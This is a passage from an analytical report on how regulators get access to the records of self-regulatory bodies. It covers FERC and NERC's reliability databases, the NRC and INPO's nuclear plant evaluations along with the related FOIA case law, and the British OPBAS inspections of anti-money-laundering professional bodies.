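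Some of the data also came from Canada. NERC sets standards for a grid that crosses the border, and a Canadian company may be willing to report to an international organization but not to the US government.

NERC and the utilities also argued that FERC would duplicate NERC's work if it analyzed the raw data, because section 215(g) gives NERC the job of assessing the grid's reliability. NERC added that the new rule was unnecessary, since FERC could already request whatever it needed under section 39.2(d). Relying on such requests would have kept NERC involved each time, because FERC staff would have had to decide what to ask for and then go through NERC's procedure for releasing confidential information.

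The Foundation for Resilient Societies supported access, alleging that NERC had failed to carry out or publish analysis when the results might conflict with its members' interest in avoiding regulation. FERC reported this accusation without endorsing it. The suspicion was not far-fetched after the NASD's failures in the 1990s, but the claim about NERC remained an allegation.

FERC commissioner LaFleur (2015) supported the proposal in *Commissioner Cheryl A. LaFleur Statement* but asked her colleagues to remember that NERC was primarily responsible for monitoring reliability. She expected FERC to order new standards only rarely, and thought the arrangement worked best when FERC and NERC trusted each other.

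### What FERC required and what it left out

FERC issued the final rule on June 16, 2016. It based the rule mainly on section 215(d)(5), which lets it order a standard on a particular subject. It reasoned that it needed evidence about how the grid was failing before it could decide whether the grid needed a new standard. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on what a standard contains, but it pointed out that nothing in section 215 extends that duty to the choice of subjects. FERC also wanted the data to help it understand NERC's assessments under section 215(g).

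FERC had the stronger legal argument. Congress gave it the power to act when NERC had missed something, and an agency that sees only NERC's summaries depends on NERC to point out its own omissions. FERC's practical case was weaker. In its order, it didn't identify any reliability problem that it had overlooked for lack of the raw data, and it promised to reconsider its need for access once it had some experience using the databases.

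The rule requires NERC to give FERC's staff ongoing access to view and download records from the three databases, or any that replace them. It excludes data on facilities outside the United States and anything that companies are not obliged to report, including older voluntary reports, such as those from before 2015 on transmission equipment below 200 kilovolts.

Some commenters had asked FERC to promise not to use the data for enforcement. FERC declined, saying it wanted the data for the purposes it had given but was free to use it for its other duties under the law. In principle, a company's outage report could therefore be used as evidence against the company.

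Congress helped FERC address confidentiality in late 2015 by creating an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for critical information about the electric grid. FERC postponed its own access to the databases until it had regulations to apply the exemption. It issued them on November 17, 2016, as Order No. 833, *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016).

### Whether companies became less candid

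FERC limited its access to data that companies must report, which greatly weakened the objection that access would make them less candid. A company that must report an outage can't lawfully stop because FERC may read the report. FERC predicted that its access wouldn't affect what companies volunteered. NERC had argued that companies would still hold back voluntary data in case FERC sought it later. The rulemaking record can't show which forecast was right because it closed before FERC had access to any data.

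The objection that FERC's access makes companies less candid is best treated as unproven. A fair test would compare how often companies filled in the voluntary fields before and after FERC gained access, and how much detail they gave when describing events, since even a mandatory report can be short and uninformative. The comparison would be hard to make cleanly because NERC makes some voluntary reporting mandatory as it learns what is useful. Reporting the wind-farm data, for example, became mandatory soon after FERC issued its rule.

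That change also brought the wind-farm data under FERC's rule. A company that doesn't want FERC to see a certain kind of record now has an extra reason to oppose making it mandatory. This incentive may do more lasting harm than any loss of candor.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the access has contributed to FERC's work, because the rule keeps the access non-public and doesn't require FERC to report what it does with the data. FERC can order a new standard without revealing whether the idea came from the databases, a blackout investigation or a conversation with NERC's engineers.

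### The audit of NERC's spending

FERC had already used section 215 and section 39.2(d) to examine NERC's own accounts. On August 22, 2011, it opened its first audit of NERC, covering the period since August 2006. NERC's budget comes largely from charges borne by electricity users, so the auditors asked whether NERC was spending the money on the work section 215 describes. They visited NERC's offices in Atlanta and Washington several times.

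The audit report, FERC (2012), came out on May 4, 2012, with 11 findings and 42 recommendations. NERC had no written criteria for deciding which activities it could pay for with section 215 money, and it treated everything it did as eligible. It didn't record employees' time by project, so the auditors struggled to see what each activity cost. It put 10 percent of salary into employees' retirement plans, plus a matching contribution of up to 4.5 percent, which the auditors considered above the norm for the energy sector. It also spent about $74,000 on office holiday parties in 2010 and about $109,000 in 2011 without fully budgeting for them.

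The auditors' finding about staffing was more serious than the one about the parties. They concluded that NERC had too few people working on critical infrastructure protection, which left it short of staff to check compliance in that area.

NERC both enforced the electricity industry's standards and ran its information-sharing center, and FERC found that the two roles had caused confusion. A company may be less candid with the center about a weakness if it worries that the enforcement staff will hear of it. NERC had proposed to separate some of the center's staff from its compliance work, and the auditors wanted clear rules on what the center would pass to FERC. In the later dispute over the databases, the trade associations argued that FERC's access would do more harm at the center because it depends on voluntary reports.

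When the audit report appeared, NERC issued a strongly worded public statement criticizing FERC's staff for releasing it during negotiations over some of its contents, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Audit Report Shows Continuing Tension with NERC* (2012). NERC was then contesting 25 of the recommendations.

FERC and NERC settled in January 2013, and NERC neither admitted nor denied the findings. FERC's *Order Approving Settlement Agreement* (2013) requires NERC to get FERC's approval before spending $500,000 or more on a single project from its reserves for unforeseen contingencies. Approval is automatic if FERC does not act within 30 days. NERC also agreed to produce its expense and employee-time records within ten business days of a written request. It agreed to consult the industry openly about the separation of the information-sharing center's staff and FERC's access to the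 center, leaving those questions to be resolved later.

### The performance assessments

NERC must also periodically file an assessment of its own performance. In the July 2014 assessment, it reported that the number of transmission failures that cut off customers, excluding those caused by weather and other external factors, had fallen from an average of ten a year between 2002 and 2011 to seven in 2013. FERC, which did not have standing access to the three databases, accepted the assessment and found that NERC still met the conditions for certification.

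FERC became more demanding in 2021. NERC delegates much of its enforcement to regional bodies, of which there were six at the time. It had proposed a new process for auditing them. Troutman Energy Report notes that FERC rejected it that January and proposed that NERC submit its performance assessment every three years instead of every five. FERC also ordered NERC to submit audit reports on all six by June 30, 2023, according to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*.

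FERC also checks NERC's enforcement work by sampling cases. It found no major problems in its review of cases from October 2023 to September 2024, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice, *FERC Approves NERC's Electric Grid Enforcement Programs Review* (2025).

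## Nuclear operators' private inspections and the regulator's access to them

For decades, nuclear operators have made the same argument about candor as NERC, with more success, to protect the reports of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States and writes a critical report on each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has access to the reports but has told its inspectors not to take copies. INPO does not publish the reports.

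### Why the operators founded INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that meeting government requirements was not enough to make a plant safe. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded INPO in response, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

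The utilities also had a selfish reason to police one another. Another accident could turn the public and the NRC against every plant in the country, so even a careful company had a stake in how the others trained their operators. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success.

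INPO is the closest precedent for a handful of AI developers testing one another's models, because it has few members, they share a reputation, and no statute created it. The utilities of 1979 had an easier start, though, because most were regional monopolies and could admit a weakness to INPO without worrying much about losing customers to another member.

### How an evaluation works

INPO judges plants against its own performance objectives and criteria, which are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules. The criteria describe what a plant should achieve, and the operator chooses how to achieve it. When GAO looked at the program in 1991, INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months.

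INPO's report concentrates on where the plant falls short. The operator must respond in writing to each area that needs improvement, and at the next evaluation INPO checks what the operator has done about it. INPO also reviews how well the company's head office supports its plants, usually around the time of a plant evaluation.

INPO gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5, and the members' chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting. A bad rating carries no legal penalty. GAO noted that INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities. INPO relies on peer pressure and shared experience to bring improvements.

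INPO comes closest to imposing formal sanctions through the accreditation of training programs. Teams of INPO and utility employees assess a plant's programs, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board can grant, defer or withdraw accreditation, or put a program on probation. The NRC does not require accreditation but accepts it as one way to meet its binding rule on training.

### What the agreement lets the NRC read

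The NRC and INPO have had written agreements since at least June 1981. That month, in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC*, William Dircks (1981) told the NRC's commissioners that all parties had signed an agreement on sharing operating data. NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) is much fuller, with five appendices. They have since replaced the 2007 agreement, most recently in December 2022, so some of its terms may have changed.

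The 2007 agreement was not a contract, even where it used words such as "shall". The NRC could depart from it whenever its regulatory duties required, though it would warn INPO first if practical. INPO could also have stopped cooperating without breaking any law.

INPO said it expected operators to let NRC inspectors and the appropriate managers read evaluation reports at the plant. NRC managers could also read final reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta for "generic review", a term that suggests looking for patterns across the industry. The appendix on evaluations did not require INPO to send the NRC any of these reports.

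The agreement did not forbid copying, but an NRC manual of August 1990 barred staff from taking possession of INPO's evaluation documents, copying them for use within the NRC or basing regulatory action on them. NRC's *Inspection Documents and Records* (2026), the current guidance for inspectors, helps explain why. If an inspector prints or photocopies an operator's document, or transcribes it into notes, the copy belongs to the NRC and comes under the Freedom of Information Act. This does not apply to a document the inspector reads on the operator's computer system without downloading it, so an inspector can learn what INPO found without creating a record that the public could request.

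An NRC employee could also watch an INPO evaluation if the plant agreed. The two bodies expected this to happen several times a year. NRC regional staff would not normally observe evaluations in their own region, presumably because plant workers would be guarded in front of officials who regulate them.

The NRC had fuller access to INPO's reports on particular events, such as an equipment failure that could recur at other plants. INPO gave the NRC the finished reports, which NRC staff could read on the agency's internal network but had to keep from the public.

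The agreement gave the NRC several kinds of data as well:

- The NRC could use INPO's database of equipment failures, under a separate contract.
- It could ask for performance figures on individual plants. Before using them in a decision about a plant, it had to verify them with that plant. If the law obliged it to disclose them, it had to give INPO as much notice as it could.
- INPO sent figures on electricity output and shutdowns every quarter, and the NRC could use these without restriction.

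Both sides could withhold fragmentary information from unfinished work and anything they had received in confidence. But if the information proved correct and mattered to a significant safety conclusion, the side holding it had to take timely steps to lift the restriction. The clause gave INPO some room to delay, since INPO would usually decide whether it had verified a finding.

### When the NRC has to be told

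The NRC mostly depends on operators to report serious problems. Its regulations require them to report events such as shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications, whoever notices them first. INPO made a narrower commitment to tell the NRC, in periodic conference calls, which events and safety issues it had judged significant. The agreement also said that the NRC would ask an operator to notify it promptly if a training program's accreditation status changed.

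In April 1990 a House subcommittee complained that the NRC had not reviewed certain INPO reports on safety at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before granting the plant a full-power license. The NRC replied that it didn't need to review every INPO document, because operators had to report any significant violation or deficiency anyway. It then decided that its staff should read the reports after all.

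GAO reported that from August 1990 the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time, had to read every INPO evaluation report and record that they had done so. They also had to check whether INPO's findings were broadly consistent with the NRC's and whether the operator had reported every significant safety issue that INPO had identified. If a report raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the NRC could ask the operator how it had responded.

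NRC staff could not name a case in which reading a report had led to such a request. They said that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. This is plausible, since resident inspectors are at the plant every day, and the reading requirement was only months old when GAO asked. If the staff were right, the reports added little to what the NRC knew, and the NRC lost less to INPO's secrecy than critics feared.

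The agreement also limited what the NRC would do with a finding. Since INPO had its own system for getting members to fix problems, the NRC would step in only over a significant safety problem it had no other reasonable way to address. If an INPO evaluation led an operator to discover it had broken an NRC rule, the NRC would treat the violation as one the operator had found itself. Regulators generally go easier on companies that find their own violations, so this clause gave operators a reason to let INPO look closely.

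### *Critical Mass* and *Argus Leader*

INPO voluntarily gave the NRC its event reports on the condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent, according to Susie Cowen's case summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, asked the NRC for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

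The NRC relied on Exemption 4 of the Act, which covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". The Act does not define "confidential". For decades courts asked whether releasing the information was likely to cause substantial competitive harm to its supplier or to impair the government's ability to get such information later. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* describes this test.

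A trial judge ruled for the NRC in March 1990, finding that the agency would work less efficiently and effectively if it could not keep its promise to INPO. A three-judge panel of the appeals court issued a judgment in April 1991, but the full court threw it out and took the case itself (order in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 1991).

On August 21, 1992, the full court ruled for the NRC and adopted a new test. Under that test, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, Exemption 4 protects any financial or commercial information that someone gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The court kept the older test for information the government compelled someone to provide.

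Four judges dissented. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote that courts would no longer check whether a supplier's custom of secrecy was reasonable or served the purposes of the exemption. The objection is strong in INPO's case because INPO sets its own custom. The new test also gave agencies a reason to request documents they could have demanded, since doing so might spare them a fight over disclosure.

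The Supreme Court changed the law again in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the amount of food stamps redeemed at each store. The department lost at trial and declined to appeal, but a grocers' trade association took over the case and lost the appeal (FDLI, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2020).

The association won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court said this was true "at least" in those circumstances, leaving open whether information can be confidential without an assurance. It also rejected the requirement to show substantial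 competitive harm, which lower courts had applied for decades. Justice Breyer, joined by two other justices, dissented in part and would have required a showing of genuine harm to the owner's business.

*Argus Leader* made little practical difference to INPO, which already kept its reports private and had the NRC's promise to do the same, but it weakened the argument for voluntary arrangements. Under the 1992 test, records that a body handed over voluntarily were better protected than records that an agency had forced it to hand over. Since 2019, an agency that demands records and promises to keep them private has had a good chance of defending that promise in court. If the NRC now required operators to give it INPO's reports, it could probably still withhold them from the public. Operators might still object to the NRC having copies, but fear of public disclosure would be a weaker reason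 than it was in 1992.

### INPO's leverage and the Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO has no legal powers, so utilities could safely defy it unless someone else gave them a reason to comply. It relies partly on the utilities' chief executives, who dislike having to explain a poor rating in front of their peers. They also have reason to press a weak company, because an accident there would hurt their own plants.

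INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor. The insurer covers damage to the utilities' property and part of the cost of buying or generating replacement electricity when a reactor is out of service. It considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can be charged more before the public learns of the plant's faults.

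The rest of INPO's leverage comes from the NRC's power over licenses. INPO can't close a reactor, but a company that ignores its advice may end up facing the NRC, which can. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on that power.

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom while also building and starting up another plant, Limerick, which took up much of its attention. Three Mile Island Alert, an advocacy group that monitors the region's nuclear plants, recounts what followed in *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. INPO identified 431 shortfalls at the plant, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. It found several operators reading unauthorized material and worried that poor radiation controls could spread contamination beyond the site. According to Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's management that the pattern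 would not change "until you personally acknowledge the need" for real change.

Pate was right about the plant, but his warning didn't fix it. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and balls of paper. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

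That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told the company's executives that Peach Bottom would not restart anytime soon and blamed sloppy management. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. INPO visited again in October and found "little clearly demonstrable action" to hold corporate management accountable, according to a newsletter quoted by Three Mile Island Alert.

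INPO had criticized Philadelphia Electric's management before, but now the company needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors. It would have had trouble getting that permission while the industry's own inspectors were saying that top management had not changed. The company's president and chairman both left in 1988, and the reactors began returning to service in 1989.

Peach Bottom supports Rees's high opinion of INPO's inspectors, who identified the underlying problem. Peer pressure worked less well, since a chief executive who was willing to be embarrassed in private could apparently resist it for some time. The case also reflects rather poorly on the NRC, which had its own inspectors and the power to close the plant all along.

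### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping evaluations from the public. They said plant workers would be less open with evaluators, and a company under public criticism would become defensive and might aim only to meet the legal requirements, because INPO holds plants to a higher standard and a plant that meets the legal requirements can still look bad in its reports. They also thought publication would turn INPO into a regulator, when its job was to encourage and assist.

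INPO's argument that publication would reduce candor is better than the one NERC made about its outage records. People admit little when they enter an outage in a database, while INPO's evaluators depend much more on people volunteering what is wrong with their own workplace. Still, GAO was reporting INPO's opinion, and the NRC's staff answered the same question by pointing to INPO's position and the 1990 court ruling. Nobody offered a measurement of how much publication would reduce candor.

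There is better evidence of what the public lost because of secrecy. When the NRC learns of a problem that may affect many plants, it can send operators an information notice, which it also makes public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case, from February 1990, concerned relief valves with incorrect settings that had caused trouble at three plants. Operators learned of the wider problem from INPO, but the public did not learn that the NRC had thought it worth a warning. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year at the time, so these cases were few by comparison. Much of the factual detail was also available in operators' event reports.

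GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. The 2007 agreement partly met this recommendation. Under it, the NRC could not decide against a public notice solely because INPO had covered the subject, but it could take that into account.

Tom Walsh, of a citizens' group that wanted to close the Nine Mile One plant in New York, complained to the NRC that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and had eliminated the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it did find an earlier case of substitution. In 1981 the NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to ten plants to examine their management controls, partly to judge INPO's effectiveness. INPO had just begun similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. The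 NRC cut its own to between three and six a year, and so had fewer chances to judge INPO.

The NRC could give the public some way of checking INPO without publishing INPO's reports. Under the 1990 instructions, the NRC's resident inspectors already compared INPO's findings with their own. Each year, the NRC could publish the number of reports they had read, significant disagreements they had found and safety issues that operators had failed to report. It could do this without naming plants or repeating anything workers had said. The count would miss any problem that both INPO and the NRC had overlooked, but the public would have more information than it does now.

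### Fewer government inspections in 2026

The agreement of December 1, 2022 does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. NRC (2026) still gave it as the basis for the annual meeting between the NRC and INPO, scheduled for August 26, 2026. The meeting was about INPO's accreditation of training programs and other initiatives, and the public could watch and ask NRC staff questions.

The NRC's own inspections have changed much more. On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted for a smaller inspection program. The new program, cuts from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections together reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC cites improved industry performance, better technology, an act of Congress and an executive order. Its latest ratings are consistent with improved performance, as 90 of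 the 95 reactors it oversees reached the top category for 2025 (Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*).

Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. Inspectors will therefore still be on site to read INPO's evaluations, but they will have fewer NRC findings to compare them with. If INPO reports that a plant's maintenance is good, the NRC is now less likely to have inspected that maintenance recently enough to disagree.

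## A British office that inspects private anti-money-laundering supervisors

A British public office can by law demand almost any record from the 22 professional bodies that check lawyers' and accountants' defences against money laundering, whereas the NRC had to negotiate with INPO to read its reports. The office has inspected these bodies since 2018 and found serious failings. The bodies corrected many of them, but in October 2025 the government decided to give their anti-money-laundering work to a public regulator.

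### The bodies and their inspector

Criminals who want illegal money to look legitimate may need a lawyer to buy a house with it, or an accountant to set up a company that hides who owns it. The Money Laundering Regulations therefore require law and accountancy firms to check who their clients are, assess the risks and report suspicions. The Treasury appoints supervisors to make sure firms comply. Three supervisors are public bodies: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the financial industry; the tax authority, HMRC; and the Gambling Commission. The other 22 are private professional bodies, 13 in accountancy and nine in law.

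The Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) inspects these 22 bodies. The government set it up inside the FCA in early 2018, and the bodies pay for it through fees. They range from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales to the Faculty Office of the Archbishop of Canterbury, which regulates notaries. Together they oversee more than 41,400 firms and practitioners, with the equivalent of 213 full-time staff and about £15 million a year, according to OPBAS (2026).

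### What OPBAS can demand

OPBAS's powers formally belong to the FCA and come from *The Oversight of Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering and Counter Terrorist Financing Supervision* (2017), regulations that use the term "self-regulatory organisation" for the professional bodies. The FCA can send a written notice to a body, or to any of its current or former officers, managers, employees or agents, requiring them to provide information or documents or attend an interview. It must reasonably need the material for its oversight work and, unlike the SEC, it normally has to give its reasons. If the recipient refuses without a reasonable excuse, the High Court can treat the refusal as contempt of court.

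A body can withhold legally privileged material and health records that it holds in confidence. A promise of secrecy to its members, like the one INPO makes to nuclear operators, would not justify a refusal, because the regulations override any other restriction on disclosure. They also protect a body that discloses in good faith from being sued.

The regulations also address self-incrimination, which is a problem in FINRA's interviews. A person has to answer the FCA's questions, but prosecutors generally can't use the answers against them in a criminal trial. The main exceptions are prosecutions for lying and cases in which the person later contradicts those answers.

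If the FCA wants an outside opinion, it can require a body to commission a report from an expert the FCA has approved, or it can appoint the expert itself. The body and its staff must help the expert.

The FCA can direct a body to take or stop a specified action to correct or prevent a breach of its supervisory duties. Part 4 of the regulations adds two penalties: a public censure, which the body can challenge before a tribunal, and a recommendation that the Treasury remove the body from the list of supervisors. The Treasury must consider the recommendation but makes its own decision. The FCA can also impose either penalty on a body that knowingly or recklessly gives it false information. It has no power to fine a body.

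OPBAS has these powers only over professional bodies. It does not supervise law or accountancy firms, and it can't use the 2017 regulations to demand records from them. Unlike the SEC, it therefore can't check a body's file on a firm by visiting the firm, and has to judge the body's supervision mostly from the body's own records.

### How an inspection works

OPBAS publishes a sourcebook that describes good and bad supervision in eight areas, including governance, enforcement and record keeping. Its staff read a body's policies, management reports and a sample of its files on individual firms, and meet with the body regularly. For its six assessments between late 2024 and early 2026, OPBAS counted more than 5,250 pages of documents and 720 hours of analysis. Some of these assessments were scheduled, and intelligence about risks prompted others.

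The files on firms are the most revealing of these records. A typical file should show what the body asked a firm for, what was wrong with the answer, how long the firm had to fix it and whether anyone checked. OPBAS found in one accountancy body's files that a firm had failed to prove it had checked its clients' identities. The body asked to see only about 1 percent of the firm's client risk assessments, then accepted the firm's word that it had fixed the problem.

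OPBAS also examines how a body decides which firms to visit. One legal body had built an AI model to predict which firms were at risk of money laundering. The model rated all new firms as medium risk because it lacked data on them, and the body thought it might take two years to collect enough. New firms were therefore unlikely to get an early visit, whatever they were doing. OPBAS encouraged the body to check a sample of them in the meantime.

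At the end of an assessment, OPBAS rates the body in each area, and the body agrees a plan to correct its weaknesses. By 2022 OPBAS had issued directions to five bodies but had used its formal power to demand information only once, according to HM Treasury's *Post-implementation review of the Oversight of Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering* (2022). The bodies evidently hand over most of their records without a formal demand, though they know one could follow.

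The FCA can share what it learns with the police, the tax authority, other professional bodies and the Treasury for specified purposes. An official who leaks confidential information can go to prison for up to two years. The restriction does not cover summaries that identify nobody, which is presumably why OPBAS publishes its ratings under the labels "PBS1" to "PBS6". A body can disclose more about itself, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority did when it discussed its first inspection in a public board paper, *Office for Professional Body anti-money laundering (AML) Supervision (OPBAS) findings* (2018).

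### The first inspections

OPBAS assessed every body in its first year. Alison Barker, an FCA director, presented the results in a March 2019 speech, *Money laundering and supervising trusted professionals*. Twenty-three percent of the bodies did no supervision, and 18 percent had not identified which of their members they had to supervise. More than 90 percent had not fully developed a way to focus on the riskiest firms. In the previous year, half had issued fines for money-laundering failings, up from 27 percent the year before.

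The Law Gazette reported that 54 percent of accountancy regulators and 44 percent of legal ones did too little supervision. Barker said the larger bodies generally had well-established supervision, so the worst results came mostly from the smaller ones.

The figures looked much better a year later. The table shows the share of bodies that met each test, according to HM Treasury's comparison of the first two rounds.

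| Test | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Clear accountability for money-laundering supervision | 56% | 100% |
| Adequate oversight by an internal governing body | 80% | 100% |
| Written assessment of the risks among members | 68% | 86% |
| Risk rating completed for members | 40% | 81% |
| Fully risk-based supervision | 9% | 86% |
| Proactive supervision | 10% | 86% |

Enforcement changed less. The FCA reported that, in the second round, 41 percent of the relevant bodies had taken no enforcement action over money laundering. OPBAS's second report also warned that nobody had yet tested the full impact of the bodies' changes.

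### Paperwork or supervision

In its third report, in 2021, OPBAS assessed whether the new arrangements worked. All of the bodies had previously shown that a senior person was accountable for supervision, but only 54 percent of those assessed could show that senior managers were effectively engaged. 52 percent made effective use of a range of supervisory tools, and 19 percent had an effective risk-based approach, although 86 percent had earlier shown that they had one.

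The drop from 86 to 19 percent suggests that much of the early improvement was in formal arrangements rather than in practice. A body can appoint a responsible director and write a risk assessment within months of a bad inspection, but it takes longer to learn which conveyancing firm is likely to be laundering money, and longer still to punish that firm. The drop doesn't mean that the bodies got worse, because OPBAS had changed the question and didn't assess every body in every area in 2021.

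HM Treasury came to much the same view in 2022. It credited OPBAS with significant progress and said the bodies complied much better with the technical requirements, but it found "limited evidence" that this had led to better results against money laundering. It also acknowledged that OPBAS's effect on the overall scale of economic crime is hard to measure.

The claim that OPBAS caused the improvement in compliance is less secure than the figures make it look. The current Money Laundering Regulations took effect in June 2017, about six months before OPBAS opened, so the bodies had new duties to meet in any case. An international assessment of Britain's defences was also due in 2018, and according to the think tank RUSI, it forced the government to admit that supervision of lawyers and accountants was inadequate. HM Treasury compared the bodies before and after OPBAS opened, which can't separate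 its effect from these other influences. HMRC supervises some accountants and OPBAS doesn't inspect it, so comparing its accountants with those under the professional bodies would have been a better test, though still imperfect.

Some cases show a more direct effect. OPBAS found that one accountancy body was not reviewing the reports that its members file about suspicious clients. After OPBAS raised this, the body changed its procedures and began setting up a secure mailbox to receive the reports. It probably would not have done this then without the inspection.

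The figures on fines and checks are mixed. The accountancy bodies issued 96 fines in 2017/18, 201 in 2023/24, and 295 in one of the years between. Their visits to firms fell from 1,660 to 1,104 between the same two years. The pandemic interrupted visits, but the bodies did more desk-based document reviews, so the total number of checks hardly changed. Across both professions, the bodies checked about a tenth of their firms in 2023/24, which OPBAS considers encouraging.

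The firms' own conduct is closer to what the government cares about. In 2023/24 the bodies were still reporting the same common breaches by firms, such as poor checks on clients and missing risk assessments. OPBAS says these continued failures "call into question the consistency and effectiveness" of the bodies' supervision. A supervisor may also record more breaches because it is looking harder, but OPBAS did not offer that explanation.

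In September 2024, Spotlight on Corruption's *Damning report proves that urgent AML supervisory reform is critical* quoted OPBAS as seeing no "material improvements" in effectiveness in the core areas of supervision. The next report was more favourable, and according to the FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve*, the bodies are now more effective than at any time since 2018. OPBAS gave the six bodies in that round 48 ratings, of which four were "effective", 30 "largely effective", 13 "partially effective" and one "ineffective". Some of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of bodies, since OPBAS had inspected a different sample in 2022/23.

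Three of the four top ratings were for record keeping. None was for supervision or enforcement, where half of the bodies were only partially effective. Overall, the evidence suggests that inspection got the weakest bodies to start supervising their members, which is a considerable achievement, but there is much less evidence that it got them to supervise well.

### Members who can leave

Barker said enforcement was weak in 2018 because many bodies put representing their members ahead of supervising them. Accountancy bodies in particular believed that tough action would make members leave. Some also did not believe, or did not want to believe, that there was any money laundering in their sector.

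The fear of losing members is reasonable. FINRA's members have nowhere else to go, but an accountancy firm may be able to leave its professional body and join another or come under HMRC. The Money Laundering Regulations would still apply to the firm, but a different supervisor would enforce them. OPBAS wants bodies to record on a shared intelligence system when they turn someone away, partly to stop that person from moving to another body.

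OPBAS can read the files that record this leniency but has not been able to stop it. By 2026 all six bodies it assessed had clearly separated supervision from advocacy for the profession, but file samples showed that some were still too "member-centric". Some let members choose which client files an inspector would see. In more extreme cases, when a firm had no written risk assessment, its professional body gave it a template to fill in so that it would comply. Other firms got repeated chances to correct a breach before the body considered a penalty.

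Differences between the professions give some support to the idea that competition for members weakens enforcement. Lawyers usually have less choice of regulator than accountants, because each branch of the legal profession has its own. In 2021 just over 60 percent of legal bodies were effective in using their powers to get members to focus on risk, against fewer than 40 percent of accountancy bodies, according to Legal Futures' *“Significant weaknesses” in legal regulators’ approach to money laundering*. In 2023/24 the average fine was about £12,070 in the legal sector and £1,890 in accountancy, but one legal body accounts for much of the legal total, and firms in the two sectors may differ in size. Expulsions are evidence against the idea, since the legal bodies cancelled only one membership over money laundering that year, while cancellations in accountancy had been rising.

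OPBAS found that larger bodies tended to supervise better because they had more staff and better tools. A small body that skips its planned visits may be protecting its members, or it may not have enough staff to make them.

OPBAS's weak penalties are another possible explanation. It told the Treasury that it had few ways to act against a body besides censure and removal, and it first censured one, the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers, in 2025. Removal would hand the body's firms to another supervisor, which RUSI's *Survival of the Fittest* notes would be harder than it sounds and might require more supervision by the state. The British record is therefore a poor guide to what an inspector with full access would achieve if it could also fine a body or dismiss its directors. It does show that reading the files was not enough to make the bodies strict with the people who pay their fees.

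### The decision to replace the bodies

In 2023, the Treasury consulted on giving OPBAS more powers (an option called OPBAS+), reducing the number of professional bodies, creating one public supervisor for professional firms, or creating one for every industry covered by the money-laundering rules. On October 21, 2025, it chose the FCA as the single public supervisor for professional firms, according to the UK government's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025). The FCA will replace the professional bodies as supervisor, which will leave OPBAS with nothing to inspect. It will also take over supervision of the accountants and company-formation agents that HMRC now supervises, for a total of about 60,000 firms.

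The government's main complaint was that having 23 supervisors for professional firms inevitably made supervision inconsistent and working with the police harder. It expected a single supervisor to concentrate on the riskiest firms wherever they were, and said public supervisors had a strong record of imposing penalties that deter. It also believed that fighting crime is ultimately the state's job. The FCA has no members to represent, so the change should remove the conflict of interest that OPBAS kept finding.

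The 95 responses split largely by sector, so a count of opinions would mostly have reflected how many responses came from each sector. Lawyers, accountants and their professional bodies mostly preferred OPBAS+, arguing that it would preserve continuity and build on five years of improvement. They also doubted that the alternatives were feasible. Banks, public agencies and campaign groups mostly wanted a single public supervisor, because they thought the existing system still didn't work and that extra powers for OPBAS wouldn't go far enough.

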